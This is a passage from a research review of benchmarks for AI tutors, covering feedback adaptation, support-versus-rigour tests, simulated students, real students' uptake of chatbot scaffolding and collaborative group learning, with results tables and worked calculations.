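Mistral-24B's feedback changed significantly between initial and revised drafts in seven ways, and six of those changes went in the opposite direction to the teacher's. For example, the teacher pointed out more mistakes in revised drafts, while the model pointed out fewer. Counting significant changes shows that a model treats the drafts differently, but not that it adapts as the teacher does.

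The comparison between stronger and weaker students has the same weakness. The teacher gave stronger students more praise and weaker students more comments about the assignment's requirements. Four of the six models treated the two groups differently on one type of comment, but that type was never praise or comments about requirements.

The instructor's pattern isn't necessarily the best one. An instructor may mostly praise final drafts because students won't revise them again, but a student might still learn more from a comment about a mistake. The study had only one instructor, so it can't show whether the pattern is good practice or personal habit.

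### Support or challenge in real lessons

*TutorMoments* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), directly tests whether a model chooses the right kind of help. In one real exchange, a tutor asked a pupil what 4/4 means, and the pupil replied "Four fourths". The tutor then explained that the same number over the same number equals 1. In the test, a language model takes over just before that explanation. In Ai2's example, the model tells the pupil to imagine a pizza cut into four pieces and asks what they would have if they had all four.

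Zhang and colleagues started with transcripts of 462 online sessions, nearly all in maths, in which trained volunteers or college students tutored American pupils in grades 2 to 7. Twenty-seven experienced teachers read 122 of the transcripts and marked moments when the tutor had to choose between supporting the pupil and pushing for "rigor", meaning harder or more independent thinking. Several teachers described each moment in their own words, and the majority view became the moment's label.

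There were 738 moments that called for support and 260 that called for rigour. The researchers used all 260 rigour moments and a random 260 of the support moments, 520 in total. Balancing the two types makes adaptation easier to detect. With the invented scores used earlier, always hinting would score 0.80 on the original mix, only 0.10 below perfect adaptation. On the balanced set, the difference would be 0.20.

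At each moment, the model being tested writes three turns as the tutor, and another model, which has read the real pupil's transcript, writes two turns as the pupil. An AI scorer then checks whether the tutor gave support, whether it pushed for rigour and whether it over-scaffolded, meaning it helped more than the pupil needed. To succeed, the tutor must avoid over-scaffolding and must give support at a support moment or push for rigour at a rigour moment.

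Zhang and colleagues tried two prompts. In the plain one, they told the model to use everything it knows about great tutoring. In the detailed one, they explained the choice between support and rigour, warned that over-scaffolding is the most common failure in tutoring, and told the model to push the pupil harder once the pupil has mastered the basics. The table shows the share of moments at which each tutor succeeded.

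| Tutor | Support, plain prompt | Rigour, plain prompt | Support, detailed prompt | Rigour, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.615 | 0.208 | 0.858 | 0.831 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.573 | 0.085 | 0.831 | 0.792 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.727 | 0.223 | 0.896 | 0.712 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.723 | 0.158 | 0.885 | 0.646 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.269 | 0.046 | 0.773 | 0.531 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.485 | 0.088 | 0.712 | 0.492 |
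| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.181 | 0.023 | 0.738 | 0.404 |

With the plain prompt, every model was poor at challenging pupils who were ready for it. GPT-5.5 did so at only 12 of the 260 such moments, called rigour moments. Over-scaffolding, or giving too much help, was a large part of the problem, and the published scores show that Gemini 2.5 Pro did this mostly to pupils who were ready for more. Gemini avoided over-scaffolding at 54.6% of all moments but at least 72.7% of the support moments, so it avoided over-scaffolding at no more than 36.5% of the rigour moments.

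Human tutors scored 0.458 for support and 0.182 for rigour, well below every model with the detailed prompt. Ai2 explains that the teachers deliberately looked for moments where the tutoring could have gone better, so the test concentrates on moments these tutors handled badly. The scores therefore don't show that the models tutor better than people. A fair comparison would need moments chosen regardless of how well the human tutor handled them.

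A tutor that avoided over-scaffolding could also get full marks for both support and rigour while treating every pupil alike. Giving a hint and asking for an explanation can each earn credit, and the tutor has three turns, so it could do both at every moment.

For this reason, Zhang and colleagues also measured how much each tutor's behaviour differed between the two kinds of moment. They sorted its actions into categories, such as explaining, hinting or asking for a justification, and calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the resulting distributions:

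$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_a P(a)\,\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

Here $P(a)$ is the share of the tutor's actions that fall into category $a$ at one kind of moment, and $Q(a)$ is the share at the other. The divergence is zero if the shares are the same at both. Suppose a tutor has only two possible actions, asking for a justification and explaining. If it asks for justifications 40% of the time at rigour moments and 10% of the time at support moments, the divergence is 0.31, using natural logarithms.

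On this measure, the models that scored best for support and rigour were not the ones that adapted most. The detailed prompt raised Claude Opus 4.8's rigour score from 0.208 to 0.831, but its divergence stayed at about 0.18. It seems to have become more demanding in general, without distinguishing much better between pupils. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly lower than Opus on both support and rigour, but its divergence more than doubled, from about 0.14 to 0.33. Sonnet might therefore be a reasonable choice for a mixed-ability class, though Opus may be just as good if most pupils benefit from a more demanding tutor.

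These divergences are rough. According to the project's website, Ai2's *TutorMoments-Preview*, they came from about 50 moments of each kind, and the method of calculation pulled them all towards zero. The human tutors did badly on the main scores, but their divergence was also about 0.18, so they varied their behaviour about as much as Opus did. They also varied it in more ways. At rigour moments, the models with the detailed prompt relied heavily on asking pupils to justify their answers, while human tutors were much more likely to let the pupil work alone.

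The scorer is another source of error. On held-out moments with human tutors, it matched the teachers' descriptions much better for support (F1 of 0.93) than for rigour (0.64), and it missed nearly half of the pushes for rigour that teachers had reported. Some of the low rigour scores may be too low, although the scorer found plenty of pushes once the models had the detailed prompt. The scorer was also given the kind of help each moment called for, which could have made it more likely to report over-scaffolding at rigour moments. The scorer was Claude Opus 4.8, so the high rigour scores of the two Claude models need checking with a different scorer.

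### When teachers disagree about the right move

One objection to all these tests is that good teachers often disagree about what a pupil needs, so no benchmark can determine which reply is right. Several of the studies measured agreement, but on different questions.

| Study | What the raters judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Whether a moment called for support or for rigour | All teachers agreed at 68% of moments for support and 63% for rigour |
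| Srinivasa and colleagues | Whether a reply met a criterion | 0.75 between experts, 0.78 between the AI judge and experts |
| Almousa and colleagues | What type of comment a teacher had made | Kappa of 0.774 between two people |
| *From Solver to Tutor* | Whether a reply was better than the reference on a criterion | 89.8% between the AI judge and people |

Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so 0.774 is high. But two people can agree that a comment is praise and disagree about whether the student needed praise. Only the figures from Zhang and colleagues concern the choice of help, and they matter most for the objection.

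Those figures are better than they may seem, because they count a moment as agreed only if every teacher who judged it gave the same answer. If three teachers judged each moment and were each independently right 88% of the time, they would be unanimous at about 68% of moments, and the majority would be right at about 96%. Three teachers tossing coins would be unanimous at 25%. This calculation is simplified, because the number of teachers varied and the same ambiguous transcript could mislead all of them. The researchers also left out moments where the vote was tied, which removed some of the hardest cases.

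The teachers disagreed enough to make small differences between models unreliable. But their disagreement can't explain why GPT-5.5 succeeded at only 12 of 260 rigour moments with the plain prompt, or why its score rose to 0.531 when the labels stayed the same and only the prompt changed. Publishing separate scores for the moments all the teachers agreed on would show how much the ranking depends on disputed cases.

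Teachers may also disagree because the transcript doesn't show what the pupil understands. The tutor's best response may then be to ask. In the earlier example, a tutor that judged the pupil's state correctly 60% of the time did no better than one that always hinted. If asking "How did you get the 5?" raised its accuracy to 90%, its average would rise from 0.70 to 0.85. A test that stops after the tutor's question can't measure this improvement.

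## Testing whole conversations with simulated and real students

Testing a tutor beyond its first reply requires a student to continue the conversation. Researchers usually simulate the student with a second language model. They can also study logs of real students using chatbots, but they can't tell from a log how the same student would have responded to a different tutor.

### What only a longer conversation shows

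If a tutor hints that the pupil should compare 2/5 with 1/2 and the pupil says that 2/5 is more, the hint has failed, and tutors can differ in what they do next. One might draw two bars of equal length and have the pupil shade 1/2 of one and 2/5 of the other, while another might repeat the hint in different words.

A longer conversation also shows whether the tutor gradually reduces its help and how much room it leaves the pupil to contribute. *TeachLM* (Perczel, Chow and Demszky, 2025) found that human tutors averaged 72 words per turn, while most language models averaged 150 to 300.

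A tutor may also withhold the answer once and then give in. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (Neagu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) includes a real chat in which a university chatbot kept guiding a student with questions, then revealed the answer when the student demanded it. Adak and colleagues distinguish this problem from volunteering answers, and say that testing for it requires a student who actively pushes for the answer.

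### A test conversation, step by step

*SIT-Eval* (Mussabayev, Zavertyaev and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models as maths tutors. In one problem, Gerald and Julia divide $100 in the ratio 3:2, and Gerald spends $10 on a book. The pupil has to work out how much Gerald has left, which is $50.

The designers of such a test first decide what kind of student to simulate, and many write a profile. *EduDial* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses excellent, medium and struggling students, who differ in traits such as motivation and self-regulation. SIT-Eval instead gives the simulated student a new instruction at every turn, based on one of nine actions, such as changing the subject, giving a vague reply, getting stuck, becoming upset or attempting a step and getting it wrong. The instruction takes priority over what the tutor has just asked.

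During the exchange, the simulated student is equally likely to take any of the nine actions, which produces enough examples of rare situations. If real pupils changed the subject once in 100 turns, 650 turns of natural conversation would contain six or seven examples, while equal sampling produces about 72. However, equal sampling also makes the simulated student behave strangely. In one sample conversation, the student panics about never understanding division, asks about the weather in the next message, and soon afterwards gives a perfect four-step solution.

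The test also needs a stopping rule. In SIT-Eval, the simulated student ends the conversation by marking the problem as solved. EduDial's sessions end when the teacher finishes the lesson or after 15 rounds. Perczel and colleagues use a separate model to detect when the conversation is over, and they also limit the number of turns.

Evaluators can score each turn or the whole transcript. A transcript score can reflect whether the tutor gradually reduces its help (fading), but it may miss an early mistake if the conversation ends well. SIT-Eval scores each turn using 12 rules, such as asking only one leading question and asking what the student means when a reply is vague. An AI judge first checks that the student acted as instructed, then passes or fails the tutor on each rule that applies.

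Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 25 of 29 checks on the problem about Gerald and Julia. It failed two when the student said "I don't understand", because it asked two questions at once and neither was about what the student hadn't understood. It failed the other two when it asked to see the calculations after the student had given the correct final answer.

### What SIT-Eval found

The models were worst at asking for clarification. With a short prompt about good tutoring, the general-purpose models asked for it in at most 10% of the cases that called for it. When the prompt listed all 12 rules, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 38% over five runs. Models that rarely ask what a pupil means will often have to guess which misunderstanding led to an answer like 2/5.

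Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall score, 82%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 73% with the same prompt. Claude's lead depends heavily on cases where the student solves the problem, in which Claude averaged 0.69 over five runs and Gemini averaged 0.32. On a plain average of the other eight student actions, both scored 0.83. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

The rules for responding to a solved problem are also debatable. The tutor must accept a correct final answer without asking for the working, and then summarise the solution. A teacher might well want to see the working, and TutorMoments gives credit for asking pupils to justify their answers, so a tutor that asks could lose marks on one benchmark and gain them on the other.

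Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the judge. To check for favouritism, Mussabayev and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rescore the top two models' conversations. Claude still won, by 84.3% to 79.0%. The published scores differ by nine points in the main results and 11 in the repeated runs, so changing the judge seems to have roughly halved the lead, although the researchers say it preserved an original gap of five points.

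The judge was right 84.4% of the time on conversations that Claude had written with deliberately good or bad tutoring, and 77% of the time for the rule against revealing information. Real tutors' mistakes are probably less obvious than deliberate ones, so the judge's accuracy in the benchmark may be lower.

SIT-Eval can't show whether a tutor's help works, because a random seed fixes the sequence of student actions before the conversation starts. A simulated student set to get stuck at turn eight and solve the problem at turn ten will do so with any tutor.

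### Testing the student before and after

*EducationQ* (Shi, Liang and Xu, 2025) measures whether a simulated student improves. The student, Llama 3.1 70B, first answered 1,498 multiple-choice questions from GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro and got 47.73% right. For each question, a teacher model saw the student's reasoning and whether the answer was correct, and the two exchanged five rounds of messages. The student then answered the same question again. The teacher's score is the student's gain in accuracy.

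The 14 teachers, all models from 2024, produced gains of 1.2 to 11.0 percentage points. The best teacher was Llama 3.1 70B, the same model that played the student. The much larger Llama 3.1 405B produced a gain of 6.1 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.8. Llama 3.1 70B also beat the two other teachers the researchers tried when the student was Qwen 2.5 72B or Mistral Nemo, which suggests that its lead did not come only from being paired with a copy of itself.

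Comparing answers before and after a conversation also reveals harm. Llama 3.1 70B turned 200 wrong answers into right ones and 36 right answers into wrong ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro corrected nearly as many, 188, but turned 75 right answers into wrong ones. A judge that looked only for good teaching techniques could easily miss this difference.

However, these gains are weak evidence of learning, because in the second test the student answers the same question again with the whole conversation visible, instead of solving a new problem unaided.

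The design also lets the student improve just by switching away from wrong answers. Shi and colleagues hid the answer options from the teacher so that it couldn't name the right one, and reviewers found no case in which a teacher revealed the answer. But the teacher knew whether the student was wrong, and its questions could make that clear. On GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question, the student started with 105 wrong answers. If the teacher's questions revealed only that these answers were wrong, and the student picked at random from the other three options, it would correct about 35 of them, a gain of 17.7 points. The best teacher's gain on GPQA Diamond was 12.6 points.

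MMLU-Pro offers up to ten options, so the same shortcut would add only about 5.8 points there, while the best teacher added 10.8. The weaker teachers also had the information about which answers were wrong but added little, so it didn't guarantee a gain. Still, part of a teacher's score may reflect how clearly it signals "wrong". Adding a control teacher that says only "right" or "wrong" would measure this effect.

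### A simulated student trained on real lessons

Perczel and colleagues tried to make the simulated student more realistic. Two of the three researchers work at Polygence, a company whose tutors guide students through research projects over several months. The team trained Gemini 2.0 Flash on the students' side of the company's lesson transcripts. They gave each project an ID number so the model could learn individual students' habits, and they added facts the student had revealed about themselves to the prompt. To test a tutor, they ran ten conversations with each of ten simulated students.

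About 70 real users of an earlier GPT-4 tutor wrote 25.5 words per turn, while a Gemini model that had not been trained on real lessons wrote 66.1 when playing a student. Training on real lessons brought the simulated student's turn length and share of the talking closer to those of real users.

The trained student then talked with leading models. It did 5–15% of the talking, compared with about 30% for students with human tutors. Most of the models asked three or four questions at a time, while human tutors asked about 1.5. Most also ended the conversation after 30 to 80 turns, compared with 150 to 160 in human lessons. That comparison isn't quite fair, because the human lessons were booked for an hour.

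These numbers measure conversational style. Perczel and colleagues acknowledge that a few rules in the prompt could produce high scores on all their measures without good teaching. Their checks on the student model also concern style and background more than mistakes and learning. They trained a tutor on the same company's lessons and tested it with the student model based on those lessons, which may have favoured their tutor over other models.

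### How simulated students mislead

A language model prompted to play a struggling pupil can usually produce the correct answer. It may write "I'm confused" because the prompt asks for confusion, without having any particular misconception. A tutor can then appear to clear up the confusion with almost any encouraging reply. A real pupil's confusion about the fraction 2/5 has a cause and persists until the tutor addresses that cause.

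*Developing Authentic Simulated Learners for Mathematics Teacher Learning* (2026) reports similar problems. Fifteen trainee teachers practised with "Josh", a simulated fifth-grader looking for a fraction between 2/3 and 7/8. Some complained that he talked too much or was too smart, which made it harder to practise drawing out a pupil's thinking.

Telling a model to act like a younger student doesn't reliably stop it from using knowledge that student wouldn't have. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students’ Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, found that strong models without special instructions outscored the average student at every grade. Prompts that specified a grade changed the scores, but no combination of model and prompt matched average students across all subjects and grades. A simulated student whose profile names its misconception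 can also state that misconception outright, so the tutor doesn't have to diagnose it.

Simulated students may also learn too easily. A model can reread the whole conversation and never gets tired, whereas a real pupil may nod along and forget the explanation by the next problem. Adak and colleagues argue that all these faults make the tutor look better than it is, either by making the student easier to teach or by rewarding whatever the simulator favours.

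A simulated student can write fluently and still have any of these faults. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) therefore argues that a simulation's validity depends on specifying what the learner knows and how that knowledge changes.

### Comparing simulated students with real ones

In *Can LLMs Effectively Simulate Human Learners?* (Martynova, Macina and colleagues, 2025), teachers tutored simulated students. According to Adak and colleagues, the teachers found the students' attentiveness, language, emotions and consistency unrealistic.

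*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured the differences directly, using about 2,000 online chats between human tutors and middle-school pupils working on maths problems. At each point in a chat, a model read the conversation so far and wrote the pupil's next message, which the researchers compared with the real one. The table shows how often the two messages were of the same kind (such as answering or asking for information), how often they matched in being right or wrong, and, where the real pupil made a mistake, how often the model made the same one.

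| Simulated student | Same kind of message (%) | Both right or both wrong (%) | Same mistake (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, simple prompt | 50.0 | 59.3 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 mini, with reasoning | 57.6 | 58.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on real chats | 68.4 | 57.6 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4.1, given a summary of the same chat | 51.0 | 67.6 | 18.7 |

A small model trained on real chats wrote messages more like a pupil's than a much larger prompted model did. The prompted models matched the pupils slightly more often on whether an answer was right or wrong, but mainly because both usually answered correctly. They almost never reproduced a pupil's mistake. Even GPT-4.1, when given a summary of how the pupil behaved in that chat, did so less than a fifth of the time.

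Predicting one pupil's exact mistake is a hard test, and nobody knows how well it could be done. A simulated student could still be useful for testing tutors if it made believable mistakes about as often as real pupils do. But the prompted models also failed this easier test, because they gave too many correct answers. The simulated pupils also varied too little with all the models, whereas some real pupils wrote at length and others sounded helpless throughout.

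Simulated students' messages can differ greatly in length from real pupils' messages. The real pupils averaged 4.1 words per message. GPT-4.1 averaged 10.9 even with a real chat as an example, while the trained Llama model averaged only 2.3. When a tutor asked whether a pupil was happy to enter an answer, the pupil wrote "yes", whereas GPT-5 mini wrote a punctuated sentence that named the option. In EducationQ, the simulated student's messages averaged 260 tokens, or roughly 200 words, which gives a tutor far more reasoning to diagnose than a one-word reply does.

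Scarlatos and colleagues tested only a simulated student's next message after a real tutor's message. Their study therefore can't show whether the simulated student would respond realistically to better or worse tutoring, which matters most when a benchmark uses simulated students to compare tutors.

### Whether real students follow the tutor

Neagu and colleagues compared uptake, or how far students act on a tutor's help, across nine collections of conversations. They report 9,490 chats in total, although the figures for the nine collections add up to 9,098. Four collections come from tutoring research, three from chatbots designed to scaffold, and two from ordinary chatbots.

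GPT-5-mini scored every turn on two scales. Scaffolding runs from 1, for telling the student the answer, to 5, for a short, well-aimed question that leaves the thinking to the student. Uptake is +1 when the student does what the tutor asks, 0 when the student partly responds but also steers the conversation, and −1 when the student overrides the tutor's approach. The table gives the average over the chats in each collection.

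| Collection | Tutor | Student | Chats | Scaffolding | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathDial | Human | Simulated | 2,018 | 3.70 | 0.75 |
| MathTutorBench | Human | Mixed | 374 | 3.97 | 0.80 |
| QATD2k | Human | Real, school | 1,971 | 3.02 | 0.76 |
| PATS | AI | Simulated | 1,920 | 3.60 | 0.59 |
| CoMTA | AI, scaffolding | Real, school | 162 | 4.05 | 0.68 |
| RECIPE4U | AI, scaffolding | Real, university | 417 | 2.43 | 0.36 |
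| StemChat | AI, scaffolding | Real, university | 422 | 2.86 | 0.30 |
| StudyChat | AI, ordinary | Real, university | 1,732 | 1.67 | −0.02 |
| MathsChat | AI, ordinary | Real, university | 82 | 1.41 | −0.07 |

Students in the research collections mostly follow the tutor, with average uptake of 0.59 to 0.80. Average uptake is 0.30 to 0.68 with the scaffolding chatbots and about zero with the ordinary ones. Neagu and colleagues conclude that benchmarks are designed around a much more cooperative student than chatbots meet in practice.

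The table doesn't show that simulated students are the cause. QATD2k, which Scarlatos and colleagues also used, contains conversations between real pupils and human tutors, and its uptake is as high as MathDial's. Real pupils can evidently be as compliant as simulated ones when a human tutor leads a lesson on a set problem. With the deployed chatbots, by contrast, students start the chat, choose the topic and leave when they like.

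Students' age may also matter. All four research collections involve school-level work, while every collection with uptake below 0.5 comes from universities. CoMTA, the only collection from a deployed chatbot for schoolchildren, has an uptake of 0.68, but Khan Academy selected its chats as examples of effective use. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to test the same chatbot with students of different ages.

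StudyChat's score of about zero also needs careful reading. The dataset contains university students' conversations with a ChatGPT-like assistant about coding coursework. The assistant mostly answered their questions, as its low scaffolding score shows, so the students had little guidance to take up or ignore. The researchers also excluded chats with only one exchange, so the figures leave out students who asked one question and left.

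In conversations with the deployed chatbots, more scaffolding tended to go with somewhat higher uptake, with rank correlations of 0.35 for the scaffolding group and 0.31 for the ordinary one. Neagu and colleagues call the link weak and inconsistent. The influence could also run in either direction. When a student demands the answer and the chatbot supplies it, both scores fall because of what the student did.

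### How far to trust the uptake scores

Neagu and colleagues checked the scaffolding score on 550 pairs of tutor replies from MathTutorBench's training data, each with one reply already labelled as better. GPT-5-mini gave the reply labelled better a higher score in 93.8% of the pairs.

The evidence for the uptake score is weaker. Two people reviewed 282 chats and agreed with the AI judge 78.9% of the time, but they saw its scores before deciding, which makes agreement more likely. They agreed with it least, 56.8% of the time, on chats with scores around 0.5, where the student follows the tutor but adds an idea. Many of the research chats score near this level, so the difference between 0.59 for PATS and 0.80 for MathTutorBench may not mean much. The difference between either of them and StudyChat is too large to explain this way.

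High uptake also doesn't mean a student is making progress. On this scale, a student who answers every question with "I don't know" scores +1, while one who answers and adds a thoughtful observation scores 0.5. The score is best read as a measure of who steers the conversation.

### When ignoring the tutor is reasonable

Low uptake may have causes other than laziness. Neagu and colleagues point out that a student can bypass a chatbot's questions without seeming rude or incapable, which is harder with a human tutor. Some students do this to avoid the work. Research on help-seeking calls handing over the task in this way executive help-seeking, and distinguishes it from instrumental help-seeking, in which the learner asks for just enough help to continue.

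But students may have needs that the chatbot doesn't know about. Someone who has spent hours on a problem may learn more from seeing the missing step than from another guiding question. Another student may ignore the chatbot's question to ask a better one. In an example from the scoring instructions, a chatbot asks whether a student remembers how to find one part of a gradient. The student asks for the general formula instead, which counts as low uptake, although looking up a forgotten formula is a sensible way to continue.

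This argument is a convincing warning against treating uptake as a measure of quality. It doesn't show how often ignoring the tutor is harmless, because the researchers had no tests of what the students learned. They recommend that benchmarks include uncooperative students and tell the tutor about the situation outside the chat, such as the student's goal and earlier attempts. A benchmark could then compare how a tutor responds to the same demand for an answer from a student who has just opened the problem and from one who has tried it five times.

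### Repeatable tests and realistic ones

The main advantage of simulated students is that every tutor can be tested with the same student. *DebugTA* (2025), which describes a programming tutor, argues that a model's knowledge stays constant, while human students differ in ability, and that a model can respond immediately to any reply a tutor gives. A researcher can also rerun a conversation after changing one sentence of the tutor's prompt. This isn't possible with logged conversations, because once a new tutor says something different, the student's recorded reply no longer fits.

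Some findings from simulated conversations don't depend much on how realistic the student is. If a tutor gives away the answer when a simulated student asks for it a third time, real students will probably be able to get the answer that way too. But a claim that one tutor's students learn more than another's depends on the simulated students learning as real ones do. SIT-Eval's findings about clarification are therefore safer to rely on than EducationQ's ranking of teachers.

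Logs are more useful for deciding what to simulate. They show how often students demand answers, change the subject or write one-word replies, and benchmark designers could weight their results by those frequencies. SIT-Eval already lets its designers change how often each student action occurs. A school could then see how a tutor handles both a typical mix of messages and a rare message, such as one from a pupil in distress.

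Real students could also provide the most important check on a simulator. Researchers could give some real students good hints and others poor ones, do the same with simulated students, and compare how much the quality of the hints affected each group's performance on the next problem. If real students did much better after good hints but simulated students did equally well after both, the simulator would be useless for comparing tutors, even if its messages sounded natural.

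## Collaborative learning, which single-user tests leave out

The conversations in these tests nearly always involve only one student. In classrooms, students often work in groups, and an AI that joins a group must make decisions that never arise with a single student.

In collaborative learning, two or more learners work together towards a shared goal and learn from the exchange. It seems to work reasonably well. *A Simulation-Based Method for Testing Collaborative Learning Scaffolds* (Wu, Zhang and Lu, 2026) cites a meta-analysis that found an overall effect size of 0.51 for computer-supported collaborative learning in science and maths subjects, close to the average effect of feedback.

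In the earlier group example, suppose Maya has written 2/5 for 1/2 + 1/3, Ben has 5/6 but can't explain his rule, and Sofia hasn't spoken. If Maya asks Ben why his rule works, and he has to draw the fractions to answer her, both may learn something. In one-to-one tutoring, the tutor would have to prompt that explanation. If the three pupils instead divide a worksheet into thirds, they share the work but may never discuss any of the sums.

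Collaborative learning also differs from AI agents cooperating on a task. *CollabBench* (2026) tests how well models work with simulated partners on household and cooking tasks, in which no one is trying to learn.

### What an AI has to do in a group

The table lists five things an AI has to do with Maya's group, and why a test with one user and one reply can't include them.

| The AI's job | With Maya, Ben and Sofia | What a single-user, single-reply test lacks |
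|---|---|---|
| Track several learner states | Notice that Ben's right answer hides a gap, and that nobody knows what Sofia thinks | A second learner |
| Choose whom to address | Ask Ben to explain his rule, or ask Sofia which answer she believes | Anyone else to talk to |
| Decide when to stay silent | Let Maya and Ben argue while the argument is getting somewhere | The option of not replying |
| Handle disagreement | Have them compare 2/5 with 1/2 instead of declaring Ben the winner | Two people who disagree |
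| Keep one pupil from doing all the work | Stop Ben from filling in the worksheet for everyone | Anyone to be left out |

Adding more turns solves only part of this problem. *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction* (2026) points out that in a two-person conversation, it is obvious whom each remark is for and who will speak next. In a group, neither is obvious, and people often signal them with glances that a text transcript doesn't record.

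Staying silent seems to be the hardest task for current models. In *Designing Synthetic Discussion Generation Systems* (2025), AI facilitators stepped into simulated discussions at nearly every opportunity, although their instructions were to act only when necessary. *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos, 2026) found a similar tendency with real discussions. Ten computational social scientists and six open models read six-comment excerpts from forums, debates and broadcasts, and judged whether a facilitator should intervene. The models were far too eager to intervene compared with the experts, who were cautious. Teachers might draw the line elsewhere. Ordinary benchmarks can't reveal this fault because they require a reply every time.

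### Measuring who takes part

The easiest thing to measure in a group is how evenly its members talk. One common way to express this is normalised entropy. If pupil $i$ does a share $p_i$ of the talking in a group of $n$ pupils, the balance is

$$B = -\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \ln p_i}{\ln n}$$

$B$ is 1 when everyone talks equally and 0 when one pupil does all the talking. If Ben does 70% of the talking, Maya 20% and Sofia 10%, the sum is 0.802. Dividing by ln 3 (1.099) gives a $B$ of 0.73.

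That makes the group sound healthier than it is. Even if Ben and Maya each did half the talking and Sofia said nothing, the balance would still be 0.63, so the quietest pupil's share is worth reporting too. The AI's share also matters, because if the AI did 70% of the talking and the pupils 10% each, the balance among the pupils would be a perfect 1.

Students can also speak equal amounts without discussing the problem. Suppose Ben says "It's 5/6", Maya says "OK, 5/6" and Sofia says "Yes, 5/6". Each has spoken two words, so the balance is 1, but Maya has dropped her answer without finding out what was wrong with it. *Measuring Inclusion in Interaction* (2026) therefore combines participation with two other dimensions: whether the group is a safe and respectful place to speak, and whose ideas the group takes up, which in this exchange are only Ben's.

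Software can count words, but judging whose ideas shaped the answer requires interpretation. *CLARA* (2026), which uses a language model to assess collaboration from transcripts, notes that collaborative behaviour is often implicit and that agreement about it varies even among human experts.

Participation can also stay about the same when the AI behaves very differently. *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) describes an experiment with 224 university students in 97 groups of three. Thirty groups were all human, 33 secretly included a supportive AI, and 34 secretly included a contrarian one. *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (2025), which compares the same three conditions, found no significant difference in how much the students wrote or how equally they took part. Median equality scores were 0.87 for the human groups, 0.89 with the supportive AI and 0.88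 with the contrarian one. A benchmark that scored only participation would probably rate the two AIs about the same.

### PISA's test with computer teammates

The best-known standardised test of collaboration is for pupils. In 2015, PISA, the OECD's international survey of 15-year-olds, assessed collaborative problem solving. About 125,000 students in 52 education systems took part, according to the OECD's *How does PISA measure students' ability to collaborate?* (2017). Each spent 30 minutes on the test and worked with computer agents instead of classmates.

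The OECD's *CPS Xandar scoring guide* prints the released unit in full. The student joins two simulated teammates, Alice and Zach, in a quiz about an invented country, and mostly takes part by choosing from set replies. When Alice and Zach want the same subject, the reply that earns credit is "Can each of you explain why you want that subject?" Each item tests at least one of 12 skills. Each skill pairs one of four problem-solving steps, such as planning, with one of three collaborative competencies, such as maintaining a shared understanding.

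In one of the hardest items, someone else has already answered a question in the student's own subject. The student has to notice this and remind the team to keep to the subjects they chose. The item's difficulty is 992 on a scale where the average student scores 500 and the top level starts at 640. Only 8% of students in OECD countries reached the top level, according to Teacher magazine.

Xandar measures teamwork, which isn't quite the same as collaborative learning. One reply that earns credit proposes dividing the questions among the team. This is a good way to win a quiz, but it means nobody has to learn anything from Alice or Zach. *Utilising technology in the assessment of collaboration* (Shaw and Child, 2017) distinguishes conceptually between dividing up a task and collaborating, although it notes that all collaborative tasks involve some division.

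The computer agents make the test fair because a student's score doesn't depend on having helpful partners, and the agents bring the problem back to the same state whatever the student replies. But this means a bad reply has no lasting consequences. SIT-Eval's fixed sequence of student actions has the same weakness. Shaw and Child add that students only have to recognise good ideas among the options, not come up with them, and that the computer has no stake in the result. TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, objected that collaboration is at its core a relationship between humans.

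The OECD checked the agents in several ways. In one check, students responded much the same when a human replaced the agent, but this is only mild reassurance because the human was limited to a small set of replies. In a better check, students worked face to face and talked freely, and their scores with the agents were moderately good predictors of their performance.

A language model could take the Xandar test in a student's place. Its score would show whether it can pick the reply a good teammate would give from a short list, but would give very little evidence of whether it could help Maya, Ben and Sofia learn fractions.

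### Simulated classmates and group-chat software

Several projects give a human student AI classmates. In Yue, Lyu and colleagues' *MathVC* (2024), one student practises mathematical modelling with several simulated pupils. Each has its own defined understanding of the problem, and a planner keeps the discussion moving as a real one might. Zhang, Zhang-Li and colleagues (2024) present SimClass in *Simulating Classroom Education with LLM-Empowered Agents*. It simulates a whole class, with typical classroom roles and a mechanism for controlling the lesson, and they tried it with real users in two courses.

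Systems like these could be useful to a student who has nobody to work with. They don't test whether an AI can help people learn from each other, because the classmates are software.

Wu, Zhang and Lu also did without human students, using GPT-4o to play a teacher and five pupils with fixed roles, such as leader, rebutter and summariser. The group discussed ten classical Chinese poems. In one version the pupils had to think deeply before speaking, and in the other they spoke directly. Thinking first made the discussions more varied and less repetitive, with more explaining and rebutting. The researchers see this as evidence that simulations can be used to screen teaching ideas before anyone tries them on a class.

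The evidence is thin. The simulated pupils were designed to follow their instructions, but children told to think before they speak may not do so. Language models also often write better when they reason first, whether or not they are in a group. The teacher agent set the speaking order, which left little room for pupils to interrupt or sit out the discussion, two of the main problems in real groups. The general weaknesses of simulated students also apply.

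*LLM Bazaar* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) instead presents open-source software for adding AI to real students' group chats. "Listeners" monitor the chat for events, such as a finished task or a claim that needs explaining. "Actors" propose responses, each with a priority and an expiry time. An "output coordinator" picks one response or none. If Ben and Maya were arguing, a proposed hint could expire before the coordinator released it.

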